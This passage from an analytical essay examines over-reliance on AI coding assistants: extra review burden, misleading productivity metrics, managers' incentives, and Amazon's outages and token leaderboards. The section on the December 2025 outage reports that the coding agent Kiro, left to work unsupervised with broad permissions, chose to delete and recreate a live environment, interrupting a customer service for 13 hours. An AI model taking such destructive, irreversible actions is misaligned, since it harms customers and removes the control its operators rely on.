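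AI review may also lead to omission errors, as the monitoring aid did in the flight experiment. A reviewer who skims a change because the AI found nothing in it may miss a problem that the AI also missed, and a long queue gives her more reason to skim. Of the respondents who answered questions about AI review, 54% said that its comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on it.

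### Work that moves from author to reviewer

AI-written changes add to the volume of code to review, and each one can also take longer to review. An engineer who writes a function herself can tell the reviewer what it is for and which cases it must handle, but if an agent wrote it and she has barely read it, the reviewer has to work these things out.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a change arrives without reasons, evidence that it works, or a person who will answer for it. The paper appears to draw on the same survey of 239 people as *Plausible Is Not Enough*. In the survey, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Among 195 who described in their own words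 how their communication with pull request authors had changed, 60% mentioned asking for evidence such as tests or manual checks, and 38% mentioned reconstructing missing purpose or context.

Suppose a change takes its author four hours and its reviewer 30 minutes. With an agent, the author spends 30 minutes but leaves out the reasons and the edge cases, so the reviewer needs an hour. The total time falls from four and a half hours to an hour and a half, which makes the team three times as fast. But the author, judging by her own time, thinks she is eight times as fast. If the team has 25 hours a week for review, it can now review 25 changes a week instead of 50. If the author uses the time she saves to open more pull requests, either the queue grows or the reviews get shorter.

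In the survey, 65% of reviewers said they would be more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request with a vague, generic description. Before reviewing, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Respondents also said how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, various changes that had passed their tests. The gap between changes made by a person and by an AI was largest for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), where 52% would probably accept a person's revision and 20% an AI's. Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and its wording differed slightly.

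These are again statements about what people would do, and the reviewers in Newman's survey reported growing pressure to be quick. A volunteer maintainer of a public project can refuse a stranger's pull request more easily than an employee can refuse her manager's.

### Polished code and lower attention

More code leaves reviewers less time for each change, and the look of AI-written code may also affect how closely they read it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that polished code makes reviewers less suspicious, so they read it less closely, catch fewer flaws and approve it sooner, which looks like efficiency. Reviewers who have seen an assistant give inconsistent answers may stay suspicious, and so read more closely and more slowly.

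According to the same theory, a heavier load makes reviewers skim. It also tires them, so they care less about doing the job well. Over time, reviewers who skim stop building their knowledge of the code, which makes their later reviews worse even when they have time.

Agarwal and colleagues built this theory of review from blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, and did not measure review itself. They collected 38,709 documents and drew a sample of 3,100, which language models sorted by theme. The researchers then worked out by hand how the themes might cause one another. Some of the posts came from companies that sell review tools, and others may be AI-written. Many people can repeat a plausible story that none of them has tested, and Agarwal and colleagues present their causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

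The other studies offer partial tests. At the company with the "2x" mandate, AI-written pull requests drew slightly more discussion than others, which is some evidence against the idea that polish makes reviewers careless. But reviewers there could see the AI label, which may have put them on guard, and a longer review can still miss a flaw that looks right. Newman's survey was inconclusive on the loss of knowledge, as 43% agreed that code review had become less useful for understanding the codebase and 38% disagreed. A better test of the chain would give reviewers tidy and untidy versions of the same flawed code and count the flaws they catch.

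Agarwal and colleagues also examined public projects on GitHub and found the opposite trend from the company's. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. So human review does not always decline as AI-written code spreads. However, these figures cover only merged changes, and a project with too few reviewers can leave pull requests unmerged.

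For 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for pull requests written by people. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work.

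## What managers see of the tools' results

A manager who oversees several teams usually reads little of their code. She relies on what other people show and tell her to decide how many engineers to hire, which tools to buy and what dates to promise customers. She can therefore over-trust a coding assistant even when her engineers know its faults well.

A manager notices fewer flaws than her engineers do. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and she hears of only one flaw in twenty, perhaps because it caused an outage, the assistant will seem right to her 99% of the time.

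### Demonstrations, stories and counts

| What reaches the manager | What it counts | What it leaves out | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One task that the presenter chose | Failed rehearsals, and work on old or untidy code | Too favourable about reliability |
| Success story | A result that someone thought worth telling | Failures and ordinary results | Too favourable |
| Self-reported hours saved | The gap between the time a task took and a guess at the time without AI | Time that colleagues lose to review and repairs | Usually too favourable, though some people guess too low |
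| Lines of code | Length | Whether anyone needed the code and whether it works | Much too favourable |
| Pull requests | Proposed or merged changes | Their size, their value and the quality of the review | Too favourable |
| AI's share of the code | Lines or commits credited to an AI tool | Who decided what to build and who checked it | Could go either way |

A rehearsed demo can make an unreliable tool look reliable. If an agent completes a task in 60% of attempts, and the presenter records three attempts and shows the best one, the audience will see a success 94% of the time. The recording is good evidence that the agent can do the task, but the audience can't reliably judge from it how often the agent succeeds.

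The stories people tell about AI coding tools become less representative as they move up a company, even if nobody lies. For example, if half of all attempts with an agent succeeded, and people at each level were twice as likely to pass on a success as a failure, two-thirds of the stories that reached team leaders would be successes, and 80% of those that reached the director above them. A serious outage can have the opposite effect, because news of it travels fast and may outweigh months of good work in managers' minds.

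Managers use lines of code, pull requests and AI's share of the code as proxies for the result that matters because these figures are easy to count. They are available every day and take the same form for every team, while a manager may wait a year to learn whether a new feature was worth building.

Figures for AI's share of code can understate or overstate its contribution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that by early 2026 more than 5% of commits in public GitHub projects carried Claude Code's name. They call this almost certainly an undercount of AI's share, because developers often commit an AI tool's work under their own names and many use other tools. But coding agents tend to write wordy code, which raises their share of the lines. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and her agent adds 900, AI's share is 90%, even if she could have written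 the agent's part in 50.

### Satisfaction and hours saved at one bank

Managers can ask engineers about a tool instead of counting code, but the impression they get depends on the question. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 survey responses about GitHub Copilot from engineers at BNY Mellon, an American bank. Of those engineers, 86% said they were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

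A manager would probably renew the licence after seeing only the first result, but might question its value to the bank after seeing only the second. The same people gave both answers, so the difference is between the two measures, not between managers and engineers. Among the 2,754 people who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was 0.34, so satisfaction accounted for only about 12% of the variation in those savings. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied although they reported saving at most half an hour a week, while more than 100 reported saving at least two hours a week and were neutral or dissatisfied.

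Both answers can be accurate. In interviews, engineers said that Copilot spared them from interrupting colleagues or searching the web, which can make work more pleasant without saving much time. Engineers' satisfaction with a tool is a poor measure of how much time it saves.

The question about time also offered too narrow a range of answers. The lowest was "No time savings", so an engineer whom Copilot slowed down had no way to say so. The highest was two hours or more, so someone who saved ten hours looked the same as someone who saved two. Wittig points out a similar fault in surveys that ask people whether they agree that an AI tool has improved their productivity, because someone who disagrees may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse. This may be part of the reason that 71% of the results based on perceptions in Wittig's review were positive, compared with 55%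 of those based on objective measures.

Chen and colleagues also interviewed three managers, who did not seem especially trusting. One said the company still found it hard to measure these effects without relying on developers' perceptions. Another said AI could produce far more lines of code than a person, but wondered how thoroughly junior engineers were testing their work.

### From lines of code to downloads

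A manager who counts code will see a much larger gain than one who counts finished software. Demirer and colleagues measured this difference in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who never used it and had been active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They then compared how much each person's weekly activity had changed from its earlier average to its level 21 to 30 weeks after the start.

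| Change in weekly activity | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | +30% |

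The gain shrinks as the work gets closer to users. In the paper's summary figures, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

A manager whose 56 engineers publish ten releases a quarter might see commits rise by 180% and promise customers 28 releases, or decide that 20 engineers could now do the work of 56. If her teams follow the pattern in the table, they would publish 13 releases, and she would need about 43 engineers to keep publishing ten.

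Even as a measure of commits, 180% is probably too high for her teams. It combines results for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with results for people who adopted agents in 2025, so it doesn't describe one group that went through all three stages. It is also an average of percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts for as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. The same calculation gives about 90% for the most active quarter of developers and about 400% for the least active quarter. Full-time engineers are probably more like the most active quarter, although some who write code all day at work rarely contribute to public projects.

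Developers may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, the researchers made the same comparison for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on any computer. Docker users made about 23% more commits in the long run, and Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. So busy periods could explain part of the 109% for supervised agents, but not most of it.

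### Why more code leads to few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the work that reaches it with human effort. An engineer has to fit lines into a working file, and someone has to review a pull request before it can become part of a release. If output at one stage grows by a factor of *G* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

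G′ = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is how heavily a stage depends on the work that reaches it. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. At zero, extra code could not make up for the shortage at all, and at 0.25 it does so poorly.

Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code changed by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each later stage gives these factors:

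| Stage | Predicted growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Commits | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Pull requests | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Projects | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.10 |

*G′* cannot exceed 1.59 however large *G* becomes, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. By the same formula, a tool that doubled pull requests and changed nothing else would raise releases by about 25%. This is a useful warning for a company that aims to double its merged pull requests, as the company with the "2x" mandate did.

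The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the two values to match these same five measurements. They call the model highly stylised. It also predicts too few files, commits and pull requests for supervised agents, probably because these agents directly help with the later stages. If future tools take over more of the review and release work, the gap between code and finished software could narrow.

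### What the release figures leave out

The 30% figure could be too low. The researchers attributed no releases to agents working alone, since those agents cannot publish releases. The rise in releases was also gradual, so some of it may have come after the study's 30 weeks. And a large new version and a one-line fix each count as one release, so a manager who counts only releases will underestimate AI's effect if it lets a team put more into each one.

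The release figure also leaves out most developers, because it includes only those who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool. Active developers gain less in percentage terms, so part of the difference between 180% and 30% could come from comparing different people. However, Demirer and colleagues found the same shrinking pattern among developers with different levels of earlier activity, and even the 90% gain for the most active quarter is three times the gain in releases.

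The researchers used app store data to check whether the extra software reaches users. The data cover whole stores and do not identify which apps were made with AI. New apps for Apple devices rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play, the main store for Android phones, recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline.

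The number of these apps rose, but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads, or ratings for Apple, that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Android and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more time and attention for new apps than before. The study also did not cover software that a company writes for its own staff, and downloads are a poor guide to such software. But a manager whose company sells apps should not expect twice as many apps to bring in twice as many customers.

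### Executives and their staff

Managers' beliefs about AI may also come from their own use of it. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,000 office and professional workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to SmarterX's *New Data Shows a Huge Gap Between Executives and Employees on AI*, 40% of the executives surveyed said that AI saved them more than eight hours a week, while 40% of the non-managers said it saved them no time.

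The survey included people who aren't programmers, and executives do different work. An executive who spends her week on emails, summaries and presentations may really save a day, but she would be wrong to assume that her engineers can each save a day on debugging. Engineers may also have worse tools. Another edition of Section's *AI Proficiency Report* found that top executives were more than twice as likely as staff without management duties to say their company had given them access to AI agents. Nobody checked either group's estimates, so the gap doesn't show which group is right.

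Section sells AI training, so it benefits from the impression that most employees use AI badly. Its sample also seems to include an unusually high share of managers. In the company's announcement on Business Wire, 24% of all workers reported no saving. If that figure and the 40% for non-managers come from the same question, non-managers made up at most 60% of the sample. An average over all respondents would then give managers' answers more weight than they have in most companies.

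*AI at Work* (2026), a larger survey by the consultancy BCG, found a smaller gap. It covered 8,989 regular AI users, and 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline office staff said they saved at least eight hours a week. Among frontline IT staff, the figure was 53%, about the same as for managers. The survey left out people who had tried AI and given up, which probably raised all of these figures.

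Executives sound far less impressed with AI when asked about their own companies. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper.

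These executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, which makes it hard to believe that 40% of executives save more than eight hours. Section surveyed only large companies, whose executives may use AI more, and people can save more time than they spend with a tool. Even so, some of Section's executives probably overestimated their savings.

Expecting a 1.4% gain after three years without one is limited evidence of over-trust, because the forecast is modest and the tools improved so much in that time that past results are a weak guide. The survey also covered firms of all kinds, so it could miss a large effect on software teams, who are a small part of most companies' staff.

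Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that AI had already raised productivity, most strongly in finance and highly skilled services. The two surveys conflict less than they seem. If 90% of firms gained nothing and the other 10% each gained 10%, the average gain would be 1%, but nine in ten executives would correctly report no effect.

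### Leaders' ratings of AI-written code

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs, surveyed software leaders at American technology companies. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, the leaders rated the quality of AI-written code above that of their own engineers' code. They praised it for being cleanly structured, consistent in style and having few obvious bugs when submitted. Yet a large majority of their organisations had suffered at least one failure linked to AI-written code in the previous six months, and incidents had increased over the past year.

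AI-written code may be tidier, as the leaders say, but it won't necessarily keep working. Tidy code can hide faults, and perhaps nobody looked for them, since most teams in the survey said they often released AI-written code without checking it line by line.

New Relic's evidence calls for caution because the company sells a product to people worried about such failures. It claims that AI-written code causes nearly twice as many critical problems as human-written code that colleagues had reviewed, so the review may explain part of the difference. More releases could also lead to more incidents, even if each release were as safe as before.

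Another vendor's survey suggests that many engineering leaders trust their measures of AI's impact while knowing that those measures are incomplete. Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software, surveyed 700 engineers and managers in five countries. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Has Outpaced How Companies Measure Developer Productivity, Report Finds*, 89% of the engineering leaders said their current measures accurately reflected AI's impact, but 94% said those measures left out important factors such as code quality and developers' fatigue. If the same people answered both questions, at least 83% held both views.

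They may have meant that the measures are accurate for what they cover, but the missing factors are mostly drawbacks. In the same survey, 81% of leaders said developers now spent more time reviewing AI-written code. A dashboard that counts the extra code but not the extra review will overstate the team's gain.

These surveys record leaders' beliefs, which are not enough to show automation bias in managers. A leader who rates AI-written code highly may never have seen evidence against it, or may have seen the evidence and weighed it fairly. To separate these possibilities, researchers could show engineering managers a quality report and a list of incidents for the same software, randomly labeled as written by people or by AI. If managers gave the incidents less weight when the software was labeled as AI-written, that would be automation bias.

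### What managers can judge better than engineers

METR sensibly suggests that AI companies survey managers as well as engineers. An engineer knows how quickly she finished a feature, but her manager is more likely to know whether customers used it, whether it delayed something more important and how many people asked for help with it. A manager who sees the whole team's hours can also subtract the time that reviewers lose from the time that authors save.

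But a manager's guess about what her team would have done without AI can be wrong too. If the team delivered nine features last quarter and 12 this quarter, the assistant may be the reason, or the team may have gained an engineer or had easier features to build. The manager knows about the new engineer, but may need her team to tell her whether the features were easier.

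## Usage targets, leaderboards and who pays for mistakes

An engineer who knows exactly how often a coding assistant is wrong may still rely on it too much, because other people deal with most of the consequences of its mistakes.

### Why an engineer with accurate beliefs skips the check

Suppose an agent writes a change that has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. A thorough check takes the engineer one hour and always finds the flaw. If she skips the check and the flaw gets through, it costs the firm 40 hours of work, of which 5 are her own. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

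The check takes an hour. On average, it saves the firm 4 hours (10% of 40) and the engineer half an hour (10% of 5). The firm therefore gains 3 hours overall, but the engineer loses half an hour, so she skips the check. She knows the 10% figure and believes it, so she isn't over-trusting the tool.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Firm's average gain from the check, after the hour it takes | Engineer's average gain from the check, after the hour it takes |
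|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.6 hours | −0.95 hours |
| 10% | +3 hours | −0.5 hours |
| 25% | +9 hours | +0.25 hours |

The firm wants a check whenever the chance of a flaw is above 2.5%, but the engineer has reason to check only when it is above 20%. A better tool can leave the firm worse off if its flaw rate falls between those two thresholds. At 25%, she checks every change, which takes an hour of the firm's time. If a new model cuts the rate to 10%, she stops checking, and the firm loses an average of 4 hours per change to missed flaws.

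Real engineers also care about their reputation and take pride in their work. Many firms also put them on call, so they have to get up at night when their code fails. If a missed flaw took up more than 10 hours of the engineer's time instead of 5, she would do the check. Output targets discourage checking, because it takes time she could spend on another change that counts towards her target. At the company with the "2x" mandate, human review did become less common, though the extra volume alone could explain that.

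Usage targets also affect whether an engineer uses the tool at all. Suppose a task takes her three hours by hand, or three and a half with an agent, including an hour of checking. Without a target, she would write the code by hand. If her manager counts how often she uses AI, she may give the task to the agent and skip the check, finishing in two and a half hours. The manager sees more AI use and faster work. But if her own code would have been sound, the firm has replaced a three-hour task with one that takes six and a half hours on average, once the time spent on the agent's mistakes is included.

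### What managers stand to lose

Managers face a similar problem. Suppose a director has bought an assistant for 200 engineers, told the board that output will rise by 30%, and cut staff on that basis. Her team leaders then tell her the gain is closer to 5%. If she passes this on, she looks foolish immediately and may have to ask for money to hire people back. If she reports success, the costs come later and fall partly on other departments' budgets, and by then she may have a different job.

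A director whose report on an AI tool is too favourable may know that it is, or she may have persuaded herself that it is true by asking for proof of every complaint but not of any praise. She over-trusts the tool only in the second case, but her superiors receive the same report in both. Suppose half of a company's AI projects succeed, and directors report every success accurately but also describe 80% of the failures as successes. The board then hears that 90 of every 100 projects succeeded, when only 50 did.

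Public promises make it harder to change course. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, in February 2026. Its head, Jack Dorsey, explicitly tied the decision to productivity gains from AI. If the gains prove smaller than he thought, he will have to admit that the cuts went too far. He may still be right, since a leader with real gains might make the same cuts and give the same reason. But his statement is weaker evidence than it would be from someone with nothing at stake.

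Incentives can also lead managers to exaggerate bad news. A manager who opposed buying the tool benefits if it fails, and one whose team caused an outage may prefer to blame the tool. Researchers would have to compare managers' reports with records of the same projects to find out whether the reports are too positive or too negative overall.

### Amazon's push to use AI

Amazon builds coding assistants, sells them to other companies and wants its own engineers to use them, so its managers have several reasons to want to hear that the tools work well. In *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Jacobs relates how engineers there described the pressure to the *New York Times* in 2025. They said managers had raised output goals and shortened deadlines, and some teams had shrunk by half but had to deliver as much code as before. Using AI was technically optional, they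 said, but they needed it to meet goals that affected their performance reviews.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that generative AI brings "big returns". He credited the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q, with cutting the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours, and with saving the equivalent of 4,500 years of developers' work. Those years were saved only to the extent that engineers would otherwise have done the upgrades by hand. Jacobs also reports that nearly 80% of AI-generated code reviews shipped without further changes, which could mean that the code was good or that reviewers didn't look closely.

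In June 2025 Jassy wrote to staff that "efficiency gains" from AI would let Amazon manage with fewer employees. According to Roytburg, the company cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January 2026. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the cuts. Jassy attributed the October cuts to the company's culture, while the memo announcing them cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology". In an open letter described by Fortune (2025), employees complained that those who remained had to produce more in less time and to build "wasteful" AI tools for projects that did not need them.

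In November 2025 an internal Amazon memo also steered engineers away from other companies' tools and towards Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon had released in July, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). The memo said that Amazon used engineers' feedback to improve its tools. Complaints about Kiro were therefore useful to the company, but a manager whose team avoided Kiro drew attention to a weakness in a product Amazon sells.

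Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In early 2026 it began tracking their token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for a model's work.

### The outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. The *Financial Times* reported early in 2026 that the coding agent Kiro was responsible. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work on the problem without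 human intervention. GeekWire sets out both sides of the argument that followed.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error". It said that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same fault could have occurred with any tool or with manual work. It also said that the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live system that customers use.

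These accounts are compatible. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, although according to Gizmodo it called this a "coincidence". An agent can delete a live system only if it has permission and decides to do it. Amazon blames the permission, while the newspaper's sources emphasise the decision. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same error, in this case a person didn't. Judging how much the agent mattered would require knowing how often engineers with the same permissions delete an environment to fix this type of fault.

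"User error" does not rule out over-reliance. An engineer might give an agent more access than it needs and leave it unsupervised because she trusts it too much, because she is in a hurry, or because she hasn't noticed how broad the permissions are. The public accounts of the outage don't describe what the engineers believed about Kiro, so it isn't clear which of these happened.

Employees also told the *Financial Times* that it was the second recent disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides therefore seem to accept that the event happened, but the only evidence that AI played a part in it comes from the unnamed employees.

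### The outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. NDTV reports figures for two of them, taken from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 120,000 lost orders, and the documents listed Amazon Q as one of the causes. On 5 March, an outage led to 6.3 million lost orders after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. Nothing in these documents links the second outage to AI, though it lost more than 50 times as many orders as the 2 March incident.

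Amazon discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document for the meeting. According to Roytburg, the first version listed generative AI as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

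Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the real cause was that its systems let one team's mistake do more damage than it should have, and that this was unrelated to AI.

| | Established or not in dispute | Disputed or unknown |
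|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | An AI tool was involved, and someone had set permissions wrongly | Whether to blame the permissions or the agent's decision |
| Shopping website, March 2026 | Before one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool | Whether the advice counts as a cause, and whether AI contributed to other incidents |
| Earlier incidents, from the third quarter of 2025 | A draft document named AI-assisted changes as a factor | Whether the draft was right, and why someone removed the reference |

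As Amazon describes it, the engineer who followed the assistant's advice from the wiki made a commission error. Whether it was also automation bias depends on whether she had evidence against the advice, and Amazon doesn't say if she did. She might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki herself, but there she might have seen when the page was last edited, which an assistant's answer can easily leave out.

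Amazon's statement covers incidents from about a week, while the deleted reference concerned several months, so the statement doesn't show whether AI-assisted changes had caused trouble earlier. The reference may have been deleted to hide bad news, as we would expect from the argument about managers' incentives, or to correct a draft that overstated AI's role in the incidents.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells AI tools and planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The employees who spoke to reporters were under pressure to use those tools while the company was cutting jobs. Amazon says that the *Financial Times* corrected some of its first claims about the March outages.

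### The disputed sign-off rule

The *Financial Times* also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes this to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the website's technology. Amazon denies that such a rule exists.

NDTV describes a different measure, again from Business Insider's documents. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers for each change and had to use a formal documentation and approval tool. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". If the measure applied to every change, however it was produced, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI-assisted work. Under either rule, an engineer who would gain from skipping a check could not decide alone to skip it.

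### The leaderboards and their closure

By May 2026 some Amazon employees were automating unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts and climb the leaderboards, according to colleagues who spoke to the *Financial Times* (reported in Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools*, 2026). The industry's slang for this is "tokenmaxxing". The employees used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that could sort email, post messages or trigger code deployments.

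Officially, the counts did not affect performance reviews. However, one employee told the newspaper that managers looked at them anyway. Another told 404 Media about cheating after management complained that they weren't using AI enough, and Mediaweek adds that the complaint came in a performance review. These few accounts can't show how common either practice was, but an engineer who only suspects that her manager is watching has the same reason to raise her count as one who knows it.

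Nobody acts on the output of pointless use of this sort, so it is not reliance. It also shows nothing about trust, since an employee can run up a large token bill with a tool she despises. But it does distort the information managers receive. If useful work with AI stays the same and employees add half as much pointless work on top, the dashboard will show a 50% rise in adoption.

Amazon closed one of these leaderboards, Kirorank, in May. According to the announcement, the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* supports their view, reporting that Treadwell said people had built the dashboard with "good intentions" but it had created extra costs. He asked staff not to use AI "just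 for the sake of using AI". Amazon has also said that a group of employees created Kirorank and that it was never a formal or approved tool.

Token costs appear on a bill, so a company can notice the waste within weeks. The consequences of a skipped check take much longer to appear, so Kirorank's closure doesn't show that Amazon would notice skipped checks as quickly.

### Amazon's guidance of October 2026

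On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo on the role of its software engineers, after circulating it internally in September, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. The memo calls token usage, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures, and warns that treating them as targets can raise costs and complexity. It also says engineers may use these measures, with care and judgement, when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance.

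*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon defends the metrics because the results that matter can take a long time to appear and are hard to isolate, and because the metrics have so far correlated well with those results. Amazon says the teams that have embraced AI most are delivering more, and that people who neither adopt AI nor raise their output figures are falling behind.

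This is a reasonable defence, but the correlation may not mean that AI caused the gains. Amazon's most enthusiastic teams may already have been the most productive, like the early AI users whom He and colleagues studied. The correlation will also weaken if people start using tokens just to raise their counts. Token counts may have been a fair sign of useful work in 2025, when few people had a reason to inflate them, and a poor one by May 2026.

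Some of the memo's advice gives engineers who believe it less reason to run an agent for show. If current AI tools do not help with an engineer's work, the memo calls this "a finding, not a failing" and asks her to document the reasons and raise them with her manager. It also advises managers to check whether the heaviest users are delivering more to match, and to find out why the lightest users are not using AI effectively.

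Whether she believes it depends on what happens to people who report that a tool doesn't help. Explaining why in writing might take her an hour, while starting a pointless agent takes a minute. Tilo notes that the memo does not say whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions, and the target for weekly use remains. An engineer who is unsure would be sensible to keep her numbers up.

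Amazon has started to look at other measures too. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, a senior AWS engineer, told CNBC the company considers "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live systems. These measures are closer than token counts to what customers receive, although engineers can still raise them by splitting one launch into two. Uber also has doubts about token counts. It had spent its entire AI budget for 2026 by the end of April, and its chief operating officer said the company struggled to connect higher token use with better features.

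### Meta, Shopify and Coinbase

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by the tokens they consumed. Heavy users earned titles such as "Token Legend", and some left agents running for hours to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The company used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. The leaderboard came down after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it.

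Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has defended heavy use by saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of their own salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result (Fortune, 2026). If that is true, Meta paid twice as much for at least five times the work. But Bosworth chose one exceptional person and gave no measurements, and an engineer with many good ideas would probably both use more tokens and produce more. A colleague who spent the same amount on idle agents would rank just as high.

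Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens, so Huang gains when other companies adopt this view.

Other companies have made AI use a condition of employment. Jacobs reports that Shopify's chief executive told staff in 2025 that using AI was a "baseline expectation" and would count in performance reviews. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to set up AI coding assistants. He held a Saturday meeting for those who had not, and fired some who had no good reason for missing the deadline.

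Coinbase's rule was harsh but limited, because it required people to start using the tools but not yet to use them daily. An engineer could obey it and then decide the assistant was not useful for her work. Under Shopify's policy, an engineer who decides this has to worry about how it will look at her next review.

### How common the pressure is

Adaptavist, a company that sells software and consulting services to development teams, published a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries in October 2026. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports these answers:

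| Developers who said that | Share |
|---|---|
| AI expectations mean they must do more with fewer resources | 60% |
| AI use is becoming a formal performance measure | 58% |
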